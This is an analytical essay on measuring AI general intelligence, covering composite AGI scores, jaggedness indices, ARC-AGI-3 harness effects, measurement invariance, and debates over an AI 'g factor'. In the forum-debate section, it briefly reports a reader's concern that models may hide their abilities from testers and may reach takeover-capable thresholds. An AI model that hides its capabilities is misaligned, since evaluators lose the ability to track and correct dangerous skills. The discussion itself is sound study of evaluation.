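A model that scores 90% in every domain and a model that scores 100% in nine domains and zero in the tenth both have a total of 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the total hides this difference and recommend publishing the whole profile, because a system with no lasting memory would be badly impaired even with a total of 90%. Reynolds (2025) objects to the equal weights for the same reason in *From Checklists to Clusters*. A score of 90% for speed adds 9 points even if the model can't retain anything it learns.

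Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a family of averages that penalise unevenness:

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ)/n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the domain scores. M(p) is the ordinary average when p = 1 and approaches the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of the scores) as p approaches 0. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores even more. With GPT-5's scores, raising memory storage from 0% to 30% would lift the ordinary average from 57% to 60%, but the geometric mean from 0% to 54%. Fourati's final measure averages M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1, and gives 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5.

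These figures depend heavily on the treatment of zero scores. Any zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. The reported geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5 is consistent with a replacement of one millionth of a full score. Replacing the zero with 1% instead would raise the geometric mean to about 39% and the final measure from 24% to about 36%. Fourati also notes that GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult reasoning benchmark, which is closer to 24% than to the ordinary average. This is weak support for the measure, because the two scales are unrelated.

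The weights are also a choice. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory of human abilities but gives half of the total to sensory and motor ability, so a model with no body and perfect scores for everything else would get 50%. Because neither weighting is a finding about intelligence, a total is useful only alongside the scores that went into it.

### Jaggedness as distance from the human pattern

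The profile above gives no extra credit for exceeding the adult standard, so it can't show how far a model's strengths rise above the human level. In the Google DeepMind preprint *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) propose a measure that can. They call a model jagged to the extent that its pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from the typical human pattern. A model equally far above people on every task would be perfectly smooth, as would one equally far below them.

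They suggest three kinds of profile. The first lists cognitive abilities such as memory and reasoning. This list is short and based in psychology, but it may leave out abilities that people don't have. The second lists practical skills such as writing and coding, which mean more to users but number in the thousands. The third follows the tasks people use models for. It would help policymakers, but it changes as the economy changes.

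To put different tasks on one scale, Morris and colleagues measure the distance between a model's score x and the human average μ in human standard deviations σ:

z = (x − μ)/σ

They cap z at a limit such as 3 in either direction, so that one extreme result can't dominate. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of a model's z-scores across tasks,

J = √(Σ(zᵢ − z̄)²/N)

where z̄ is the mean of the N scores. Their worked example uses AIME 2025, which has 15 questions, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. The human averages are 6.24 questions (with a standard deviation of 3.5) and 64.2% (with a standard deviation of 22.8).

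| Model | AIME 2025 | z | ARC-AGI-1 | z | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 0.91 |

With two tasks, J is half the distance between the z-scores. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, that is (1.99 + 1.02)/2, or about 1.50. The newer model improved on both tasks but much more on the visual puzzles, so its profile is smoother.

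The example is only an illustration, and it shows some difficulties. A model with perfect scores on both tests would have z-scores of 2.50 and 1.57 and a J of 0.47, so it would still count as jagged. Because Gemini 2.5 Pro was already close to the maximum in mathematics, its successor was almost certain to be less jagged if it improved on the puzzles. The two human groups also differ, since AIME contestants are strong mathematics students whom Morris and colleagues treat as experts. Compared with ordinary adults, both models would probably reach the cap of 3 in mathematics, which would raise their indices to about 2.0 and 1.3.

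A model's score on the index should also be compared with those of individual people, whose abilities are uneven too. The preprint uses group averages as its baseline, and a person who was average at everything would have a J of zero. But if scores on two tests are normally distributed and correlate at 0.4, individuals have an average J of about 0.44. By that standard, Gemini 3 Pro was roughly twice as uneven as a typical person, although two tests are far too few for a firm conclusion.

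Morris and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning and RLVR may make models more jagged by pushing them towards specific goals, while different pretraining data may make them smoother. They did not test this, though Granite-3.3's lopsided results after mid-training without code or science are consistent with the general idea.

### What one success predicts

Unevenness matters in practice because people usually judge what someone can do from a small sample of their work. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, that this works for people, whose skill at one task often predicts their skill at similar ones, but not for AI. Someone who can solve competition mathematics problems can almost certainly do school arithmetic, but a model that solves such problems may still fail at arithmetic.

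One of Mitchell's examples is a word problem from a study by researchers at Apple. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, since the size of the kiwis doesn't matter. Adding irrelevant details like this made several models perform dramatically worse. She also reports that GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones.

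Her argument is consistent with the strong correlations between benchmarks, because correlations reflect how models compare with each other, not how high they score. Suppose three models score 90%, 94% and 98% on the original word problems and 40%, 50% and 60% on the versions with irrelevant details. The correlation is perfect, but the second model fails half of the altered problems despite solving 94% of the originals. Models' rankings on one task can therefore predict their rankings on another even when success on the first is a poor guide to success on the second.

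The evidence for a general difference between models and people is still weak. Mitchell's examples come from models that newer ones have long since surpassed, and a collection of surprising failures doesn't show how often such failures happen. To compare people and models fairly, researchers would have to give people and current models the same pairs of similar tasks, then measure how often each fails at the second task after succeeding at the first.

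### One model, several scores

Results from the summer and autumn of 2026 show how quickly a model's weakness can disappear and how much it can depend on the test conditions. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. A player has to explore each game, work out its rules and goal, and plan a solution. People can solve all the games, and a model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

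OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics but scored 7.8% on these games in July. OpenAI traced much of this failure to the harness, the software that shows the model each state of the game and passes on its moves. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. On the public games, keeping the reasoning and summarising old material instead of dropping it raised the score from 13.3% to 38.3%. That was still below the 48% that OpenAI estimates for the average human tester, so the harness explained much of the weakness, but not all.

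The next model, GPT-6 Astra, did far better. The table gives some of its scores from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The other harness uses OpenAI's context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long records.

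| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness and the earlier model scored 7.8%, a difference of 55 points. Many reports instead compare the 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different harness. Changing the harness raised Astra's score by 36 points at maximum reasoning effort and by more than 61 points with no reasoning effort. Because the effect of the harness depends on the other settings, nobody can divide the 99.9% between the model and the harness.

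A description of a model's ability therefore needs to include the test conditions, such as "Astra with its own notes" or "Astra with OpenAI's context management". Which is fairer depends on the purpose. The human testers remembered their thoughts from one move to the next, so a harness that preserves the model's reasoning is closer to their situation in that respect. It also resembles what users get in OpenAI's products. However, ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, which also gives every company's model the same conditions.

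In a third set-up, Astra could write and run code, and it built tools for individual games, such as a maze solver. The human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad, and ARC Prize treats Astra's results in this set-up as the joint performance of the model and its tools. Morris and colleagues also distinguish between a model and a system, and their index compares the model alone with people who have no tools.

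Astra's success leaves gaps in the human-based profile. Hendrycks and colleagues relate ARC-AGI-3 to their test of adaptation, in which a player sorts cards by an unstated rule that changes without warning. GPT-5 scored zero on this test. Astra might well pass it, but that would add just one point to the total. The ARC-AGI-3 games also provide little evidence about memory between sessions. Because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is an AGI.

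### The same test in people and in models

Comparing a model's score with a person's assumes that the test measures the same ability in both. Psychologists face a similar problem when they compare groups of people. If a mathematics test consists of long word problems in English, recent immigrants may score lower than native speakers who are no better at mathematics. A test has measurement invariance if equal ability leads to the same distribution of scores in every group:

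P(score | ability, group) = P(score | ability)

In the usual statistical model, each group has its own line,

score = τ + λ · ability + error

where τ is the expected score at average ability and λ is the number of points that each unit of ability adds. Comparing the groups' average abilities fairly requires the same τ and λ in both. As an invented example, suppose a reasoning test follows 50 + 10 × ability in people, but 80 + 2 × ability in models that have seen thousands of similar puzzles. A score of 80 then means exceptional reasoning in a person (an ability of 3) and ordinary reasoning in a model (an ability of 0).

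This could well be true of some tests in the human-based profile. One working-memory task presents the words "Fleep, Zorp, Glim, Chair" and asks for them in alphabetical order. A person has to hold the words in mind while sorting them. A language model still has them in its input when it answers, like a person who can look at the list. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both earned full marks for working memory in text, but those marks may show very little about the ability to hold words in mind, which is what limits people on this task.

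The bias can also run the other way. Anyone who can read can easily count the r's in "raspberry" because the letters are visible, but a model receives whole tokens and has to know how each is spelled. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute part of GPT-4's poor result in reading and writing to this difficulty. A person with the same problem would probably struggle to read, whereas GPT-4 could summarise a page of text.

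Mitchell's version of the objection, in The Yale Review, is that tests such as the bar exam rely on candidates not having memorised large parts of the internet, so a score that predicts success for a person may not do so for a model. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives a related warning about tests designed to measure reasoning. It concludes that the leading models' reasoning still depended on the knowledge covered by their training, and that this had created new forms of contamination. That analysis predates ARC-AGI-3 and Astra.

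Hendrycks and colleagues partly accept the objection. They point out that reasoning tests predict people's performance on other mental tests but may not do so for AI, so they give reasoning the same weight as every other domain. They treat its tests as direct measures of abstract reasoning, not as a proxy for overall intelligence. This answers the objection well if a score only means that a model can complete abstract patterns, because then it doesn't matter whether people do so in the same way. But the domain's definition requires solving new problems without relying exclusively on learned habits, and a correct answer alone can't show that a model has done this.

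As more practical safeguards, they also use private sets of pattern puzzles, recommend rewording questions to detect memorised answers, and let testers replace any benchmark with a better one. These measures make it harder to pass by recalling particular answers, but protect less against extensive practice on the same type of puzzle, which a model may have had and a typical adult has not.

A direct test for invariance would give the same questions to many people and many models, then check whether τ and λ are the same for both groups. A single model's profile can't provide this evidence, but its errors can offer a clue. If a model fails the questions people find easiest and solves those they find hardest, it is probably not using the ability that determines how difficult the questions are for people.

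Morris and colleagues stress a different kind of validation, checking whether models that pass cognitive tests also do well at practical tasks. By this standard, a memory test could be useful even if models passed it in a completely different way from humans, as long as models with higher scores also did better at work such as keeping track of a long project.

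## How far the human model of ability fits language models

Research on g concerns how people differ from one another. Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining Intelligence*, recount Arthur Jensen's argument that g isn't a mental process. A researcher can study a mental process in a single person, as Hermann Ebbinghaus did by testing his own memory, but can find g only by comparing people. If everyone had identical abilities, g would have no differences to summarise, however well everyone could reason.

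A strong general factor across models therefore doesn't show that one model's skills depend on each other. A correlation across individuals can even reverse within a single individual. Fast typists tend to make fewer mistakes than slow typists, but a typist who speeds up makes more mistakes.

Psychologists have also studied how abilities vary together within one person. Gignac and Szodorai describe a study in which 101 people took nine tests of memory and speed on 100 occasions over six months. Apart from steady improvement with practice, each person's scores tended to rise and fall together, though the tests correlated less strongly than they do across people. Gignac and Szodorai think this makes a shared basis for abilities more plausible, but changes in sleep could produce the same pattern. A finished model's abilities don't vary from day to day, so the closest equivalent would be to test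 many checkpoints from one training run, remove the upward trend, and see which skills still rise and fall together.

Models also differ from people in that developers build them to outperform earlier models. Scores on two unrelated skills can therefore correlate across releases simply because both keep rising.

A reader commenting on *Contra Alexander on the Bitter Lesson and IQ*, a forum post about whether IQ is a useful idea for AI, attributes much of human g to people's brains having roughly the same architecture. The reader thinks AI systems have no g apart from the amount of computation they use, but calls this a huge caveat. But language models are also similar in design, so the reader's own argument suggests that they should have a general factor too. The post's author finds IQ useful for anyone who mainly wants models to predict text better, and recommends several separate factors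 for anyone concerned that models lack memory, vision or motor skills.

### The forum debate about an AI IQ

The idea of a single level of ability also affects what people expect from dangerous AI. *There is no IQ for AI*, a forum essay from the GPT-4 era, argues that many people picture AI progress as a rising IQ and therefore expect "warning shots", accidents serious enough to alert governments before a catastrophe.

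The author argues against an AI IQ mainly because AI systems gained abilities in the wrong order by human standards. Image generators rivalled skilled painters but drew extra fingers, and models that wrote rhyming poetry couldn't count the letter i in "inconspicuous". GPT-3's new abilities surprised the researchers who built it, which the author takes as a sign that nobody had identified a g factor. The author also thinks fine-tuning and added tools weaken the idea of an AI IQ, because an AI system is no longer a single piece of software.

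One reader replied that the essay mixes two meanings of IQ. In the modest sense, success at one task gives some information about success at others, and GPT-4's improvement on many tasks at once fits this well. The stricter sense requires predictions about particular skills. Correlations between benchmarks support the modest sense but leave a lot of uncertainty. If two benchmarks correlate at 0.73, a typical figure for language models, a model's score on one narrows the likely range of its score on the other by only about a third, because √(1 − 0.73²) is 0.68. The order in which models acquire abilities depends instead on how hard each task is for them. Because g measures differences between individuals, it wouldn't predict that order even in people.

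The same reader pointed out that a strong general factor would make warning shots less likely. If dangerous skills improve together, the skills a model needs to cause a catastrophe might all emerge at about the same time, leaving little opportunity for a smaller accident first.

Another reader asked why researchers couldn't use good benchmarks to track many specific skills, without any idea of IQ. The reader listed several ways this could fail:

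- Nobody may make good enough benchmarks.
- There may be no useful threshold left between current models and ones that could take over.
- Models may cross all the important thresholds at once.
- Models may hide their abilities.
- Testers may not try hard enough to bring those abilities out.
- People may see a model cross a line and simply move the line.

The reader thought these problems were either solvable or unlikely. Only the risk of crossing all the thresholds at once depends much on how closely abilities rise together.

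### Deep or contingent

Epoch AI describes two extreme worlds that could both produce a strong general factor. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise this one ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate and developers have to work on each one. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers pay to improve all the abilities.

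AI systems have shown both patterns. AlphaGo was superhuman at the board game go but could do nothing else. Early language models learned from largely unselected web text and overtook specialised programs at many language tasks. But web text contains examples of many of those tasks, so the models may have learned each one separately.

In the contingent world, unlike the other, developers have to pay for every gain on every benchmark. Epoch AI expects that abilities could still improve broadly there, but only while growth and investment continue.

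Epoch AI suggests that developers' spending on specialised reinforcement learning environments (sets of tasks with a way of scoring attempts) may be better evidence for the contingent world than its "Claudiness" component. If training carried over well, buying a separate environment for each industry might seem wasteful. But Epoch AI acknowledges that developers might do this even if transfer were excellent. Direct practice might still be the cheapest way to satisfy customers in a particular industry. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) attribute major recent gains in ability to growing computation for reinforcement learning. This evidence is also inconclusive, because a large investment could produce either broad or narrow gains.

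Epoch AI proposes testing models on something unusual that their training data didn't include, then checking whether the scores follow the general dimension. Outsiders can't easily choose such a test, because they don't know what the models were trained on. Benchmarks on which leading models do badly also tend to attract the most attention, which could bias the choice.

The truth could easily lie between these extremes, and even weak transfer could then matter a lot. Suppose training in one field raises the score in that field by 10 points and the score in every other field by 1 point. An experiment that trained a model in a single field would find little transfer. But a developer who trained a model in 20 fields would raise the score in each by 10 + 19 × 1 = 29 points, and the score in an untrained field by 20. This assumes that the gains add up, which they might not if every field teaches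 the same habit, such as checking answers, because the model can benefit from learning it only once. Training in several fields can also do harm. Hu and colleagues' small model got worse at mathematics after training on three domains together.

### Explanations of human g applied to models

Scale is the obvious candidate for a common cause of models' scores. Psychologists are still looking for a physical quantity behind g, but developers know how many parameters a model has and how much computation they used to train it. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the general factor correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters, and the steepest gains came below about 10 billion parameters. But training an existing model on mathematics doesn't change its size and adds relatively little computation, so scale is no reason to expect the model to improve at law.

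Thomson's sampling theory also has a counterpart in language models, where the elements could be small skills learned from training text, such as reading a table or rearranging an equation. Developers' datasets overlap but cover each skill to different extents, so scores on tests that require the same skills will correlate. Transfer can then be stronger in one direction than the other. Suppose a mathematics test uses 80 elements and a coding test uses 20, all of them among the 80. If the elements vary independently and equally between models, the two scores correlate at 20/√(80 × 20) = 0.5. Training that strengthens all the mathematics elements also strengthens all the coding elements, but training for the coding test strengthens only a quarter of the mathematics elements. Hu and colleagues found an asymmetry in this direction, which their symmetrical measure of distance couldn't explain.

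If mutualism applies to models, learning algebra might help a model learn physics from fewer examples. A physics test immediately after the algebra training could miss this benefit, because the model wouldn't have trained on physics yet. Researchers would have to train it on physics next and measure how quickly it improved. Llama has shown a delayed benefit, as extra mid-training didn't raise its scores at first but helped it learn more from later reinforcement learning. However, both stages were mainly about mathematics, so this isn't evidence that one subject helped another.

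Developers invest in many abilities at once and design each new model to beat the last one on a published list of tests. This has no close human counterpart. Schools also teach many subjects, but they don't design their pupils to outscore the previous year's on such a list.

| Explanation | Why scores rise together | Effect of training one domain |
|---|---|---|
| One underlying ability (deep) | Models differ in how much of it they have | Every test improves, in proportion to its loading on the general factor |
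| Scale | Larger models learn more about everything | Other domains stay flat, because scale has hardly changed |
| Overlapping data and skills (sampling) | Tests need some of the same skills | Other domains improve according to the skills they share, sometimes in only one direction |
| Skills that aid each other (mutualism) | Each skill makes others easier to learn | Other domains may change little at first but improve faster with later training |
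| Broad investment (contingent) | Developers pay for many skills at once | Other domains stay flat, or get worse if the new training displaces old skills |

The single-domain experiments count against a pure version of the deep world, because gains were uneven and some scores fell. Overlapping skills explain the results better, but a large role for scale or investment is still possible. The table lists almost the same prediction for scale and investment. To separate them, researchers could train models of several sizes on the same data. If scores on every subject rose with size, investment in separate skills couldn't be the reason.

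### Fluid and crystallised ability

The analogy has some plausibility when extended to the training stages, with pretraining as the source of crystallised ability and reasoning training as the source of fluid ability. Models learn most of their facts in pretraining, and reinforcement learning on mathematics and code seems to have helped Granite-3.3 use science it had already learned.

Reasoning training is not a close match for fluid ability. In Cattell's theory, people use fluid ability to acquire knowledge, whereas a model acquires much of its knowledge before reasoning training and needs that knowledge to benefit from it. Reasoning training also consists of practice on thousands of similar problems, and psychologists count practised skills as crystallised ability.

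*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) regards a model's circuits as crystallised understanding because they no longer change once training stops. A circuit is a part of a network that carries out a particular computation, such as addition on a clock face. The paper treats fluid understanding as a separate question and notes that models typically struggle to discover new principles while solving a problem. GPT-6 Astra's success at the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 has since weakened that observation.

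A model with fixed weights may still adapt in this way, because it can also learn from its input, including the record of its own earlier moves. *Decomposing OpenAI Chief Scientist on Continual Learning, ICL, CoT Monitoring, Compute Discipline*, a second-hand summary of an interview, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist thinks such learning has been a motive for scaling up the GPT series since GPT-3.

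Better reasoning training doesn't guarantee better results on a test of fluid ability. *PRELUDE* (2025) presents a reading test and compares it to fluid intelligence tests because it requires new conclusions that a web search can't supply. Advanced reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5, did worse with relevant text than without it. *PRELUDE* suggests that strong models may rely on what they already know and ignore the text. If so, crystallised knowledge was interfering with the reasoning the test was meant to measure. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may handle long texts better.

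Ilić and Gignac looked for a separate fluid factor and didn't find one. They had classed HellaSwag, a test of everyday situations, as a fluid test along with two mathematics tests. But HellaSwag correlated at 0.95 with a reading test and at only 0.45 with one of the mathematics tests. The human categories didn't fit these scores, though Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that their fluid tests were poor. None of them used abstract patterns, the standard way to test fluid ability in people.

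### Achievement or intelligence

Gignac and Szodorai reserve the word "intelligence" for success at new tasks. An achievement test measures what someone has studied, so the same questions can test intelligence in one person and achievement in another. One of their examples is remembering a string of digits. Most adults manage about seven, but two students reached 68 and 82 after roughly 250 hours of practice, and one of them later reached 106. In another study, practice with digits did not improve people's memory for letters. People who repeated a 36-question reasoning test on abstract patterns also improved, solving about two more questions each time, apparently because they became familiar with the test and found better strategies.

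Models have often been trained on material similar to their tests, so Gignac and Szodorai think the evidence favours "artificial achievement" over artificial intelligence. Ilić and Gignac call their general factor "artificial general ability" and leave open whether it reflects intelligence or achievement.

Ilić and Gignac also discuss a challenge that the psychologist Douglas Detterman set in 2011, after IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. He proposed that experts write a new set of IQ tests for computers. In the easier version, programmers could supply data and algorithms afterwards to suit the questions. In the harder one, the computer could use only the data and algorithms it already had. Ilić and Gignac think language models may partly meet the harder standard, because developers know they shouldn't train models on the benchmarks. But models still make errors that people of lower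 ability easily avoid.

One objection to distinguishing achievement from intelligence is that human intelligence tests also include learned material, such as vocabulary. Gignac and Szodorai could reply that most people haven't studied specifically for a vocabulary test, but the distinction then depends on a model's training history, which developers rarely disclose. Success on new kinds of problem, such as Astra's scores on unfamiliar games, is also hard to explain as achievement alone, although practice on other games may have helped Astra.

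Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks reject the sceptical view in a *Nature* commentary. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they conclude that current systems are generally intelligent by reasonable standards, once people compare them fairly and don't judge them by their resemblance to humans. Part of this disagreement is about definitions. Gignac and Szodorai reject definitions based on reaching a human level. They use "general intelligence" for the positive correlations between abilities, which researchers have found even in dogs and deer, so a system could have general intelligence in this sense without reaching a human level, or the reverse.

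### Two students of competitive programming

In the November 2025 podcast interview *Ilya Sutskever*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever why models do so well on tests but have less economic impact than their scores suggest. Sutskever compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel both expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thinks models resemble the first student, but are even more extreme, because developers collect every programming problem they can find and then generate more.

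The comparison between the two students is persuasive partly because of how it selects them. Anyone who does very well after 100 hours of practice must learn quickly, and quick learners tend to succeed at other things. The student with 10,000 hours may be just as talented, and the story gives no evidence that the extra practice did harm. For models, this means that a high score after heavy practice is weak evidence of an ability to learn.

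Sutskever offers two possible reasons for the gap between models' test scores and their usefulness. Reinforcement learning may make models too single-minded, or developers may choose training environments that resemble the tests they want their models to do well on. He has heard that all the companies have teams making new environments. He also says they may now use more computation for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, but he bases this on Twitter posts, which *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) calls a vague source. By contrast, he thinks pretraining improves a model more or less uniformly at everything. On this account, pretraining looks more like the deep world and reinforcement learning more like the contingent one.

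Sutskever claims more broadly that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Patel asks whether pretraining might be equivalent to a person's first 15 years, or to evolution. Sutskever sees similarities but thinks neither matches. He says a 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of a model's data and knows much less, but understands it more deeply. A person who takes in 30,000 words a day meets about 160 million in 15 years, whereas K2-Horizon's largest model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens.

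Evolution might explain why people learn to see or walk so easily, but Sutskever thinks it can't explain why they learn mathematics and programming so well, because these skills are too recent. He concludes that people may have a better way of learning. This is plausible but uncertain, since people may learn mathematics with abilities that evolved for other purposes, such as spatial reasoning.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is more optimistic about reinforcement learning. He argues that early language models began to generalise only when developers replaced narrow collections of text with a broad sample of the web, as OpenAI did for GPT-2. He expects reinforcement learning to generalise in the same way as it expands from mathematics competitions to code and many other tasks. This forecast is based on an analogy, and it could hold even if training in any single domain transfers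 only weakly, provided that small gains from many domains add up. Amodei also accepts that it is a puzzle why models need so much more data than people do.

The blogger shash42 treats generalisation as a matter of degree in *Does "generalization" generalize?*. How well a model answers a question depends on how far the question is from the model's training data and how much the model has practised on similar material. A fair comparison of people and models would therefore need tasks that are similarly far from what each has learned. Sutskever doesn't make such a comparison, and his main example of poor generalisation is an anecdote about a model that creates a second bug when it fixes the first, then brings back the first.

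Comparing how quickly people and models learn something new would test his claim more directly. Gignac and Szodorai point out that intelligence tests measure learning only briefly, because a psychologist has perhaps 90 minutes with each person, and that longer tests may be more practical with AI. They also cite a small network, trained on recordings of one child's everyday experience, that learned to match many words to objects. It needed far more than one example per word, but its success suggests that at least some human learning requires neither a special mechanism nor trillions of words.
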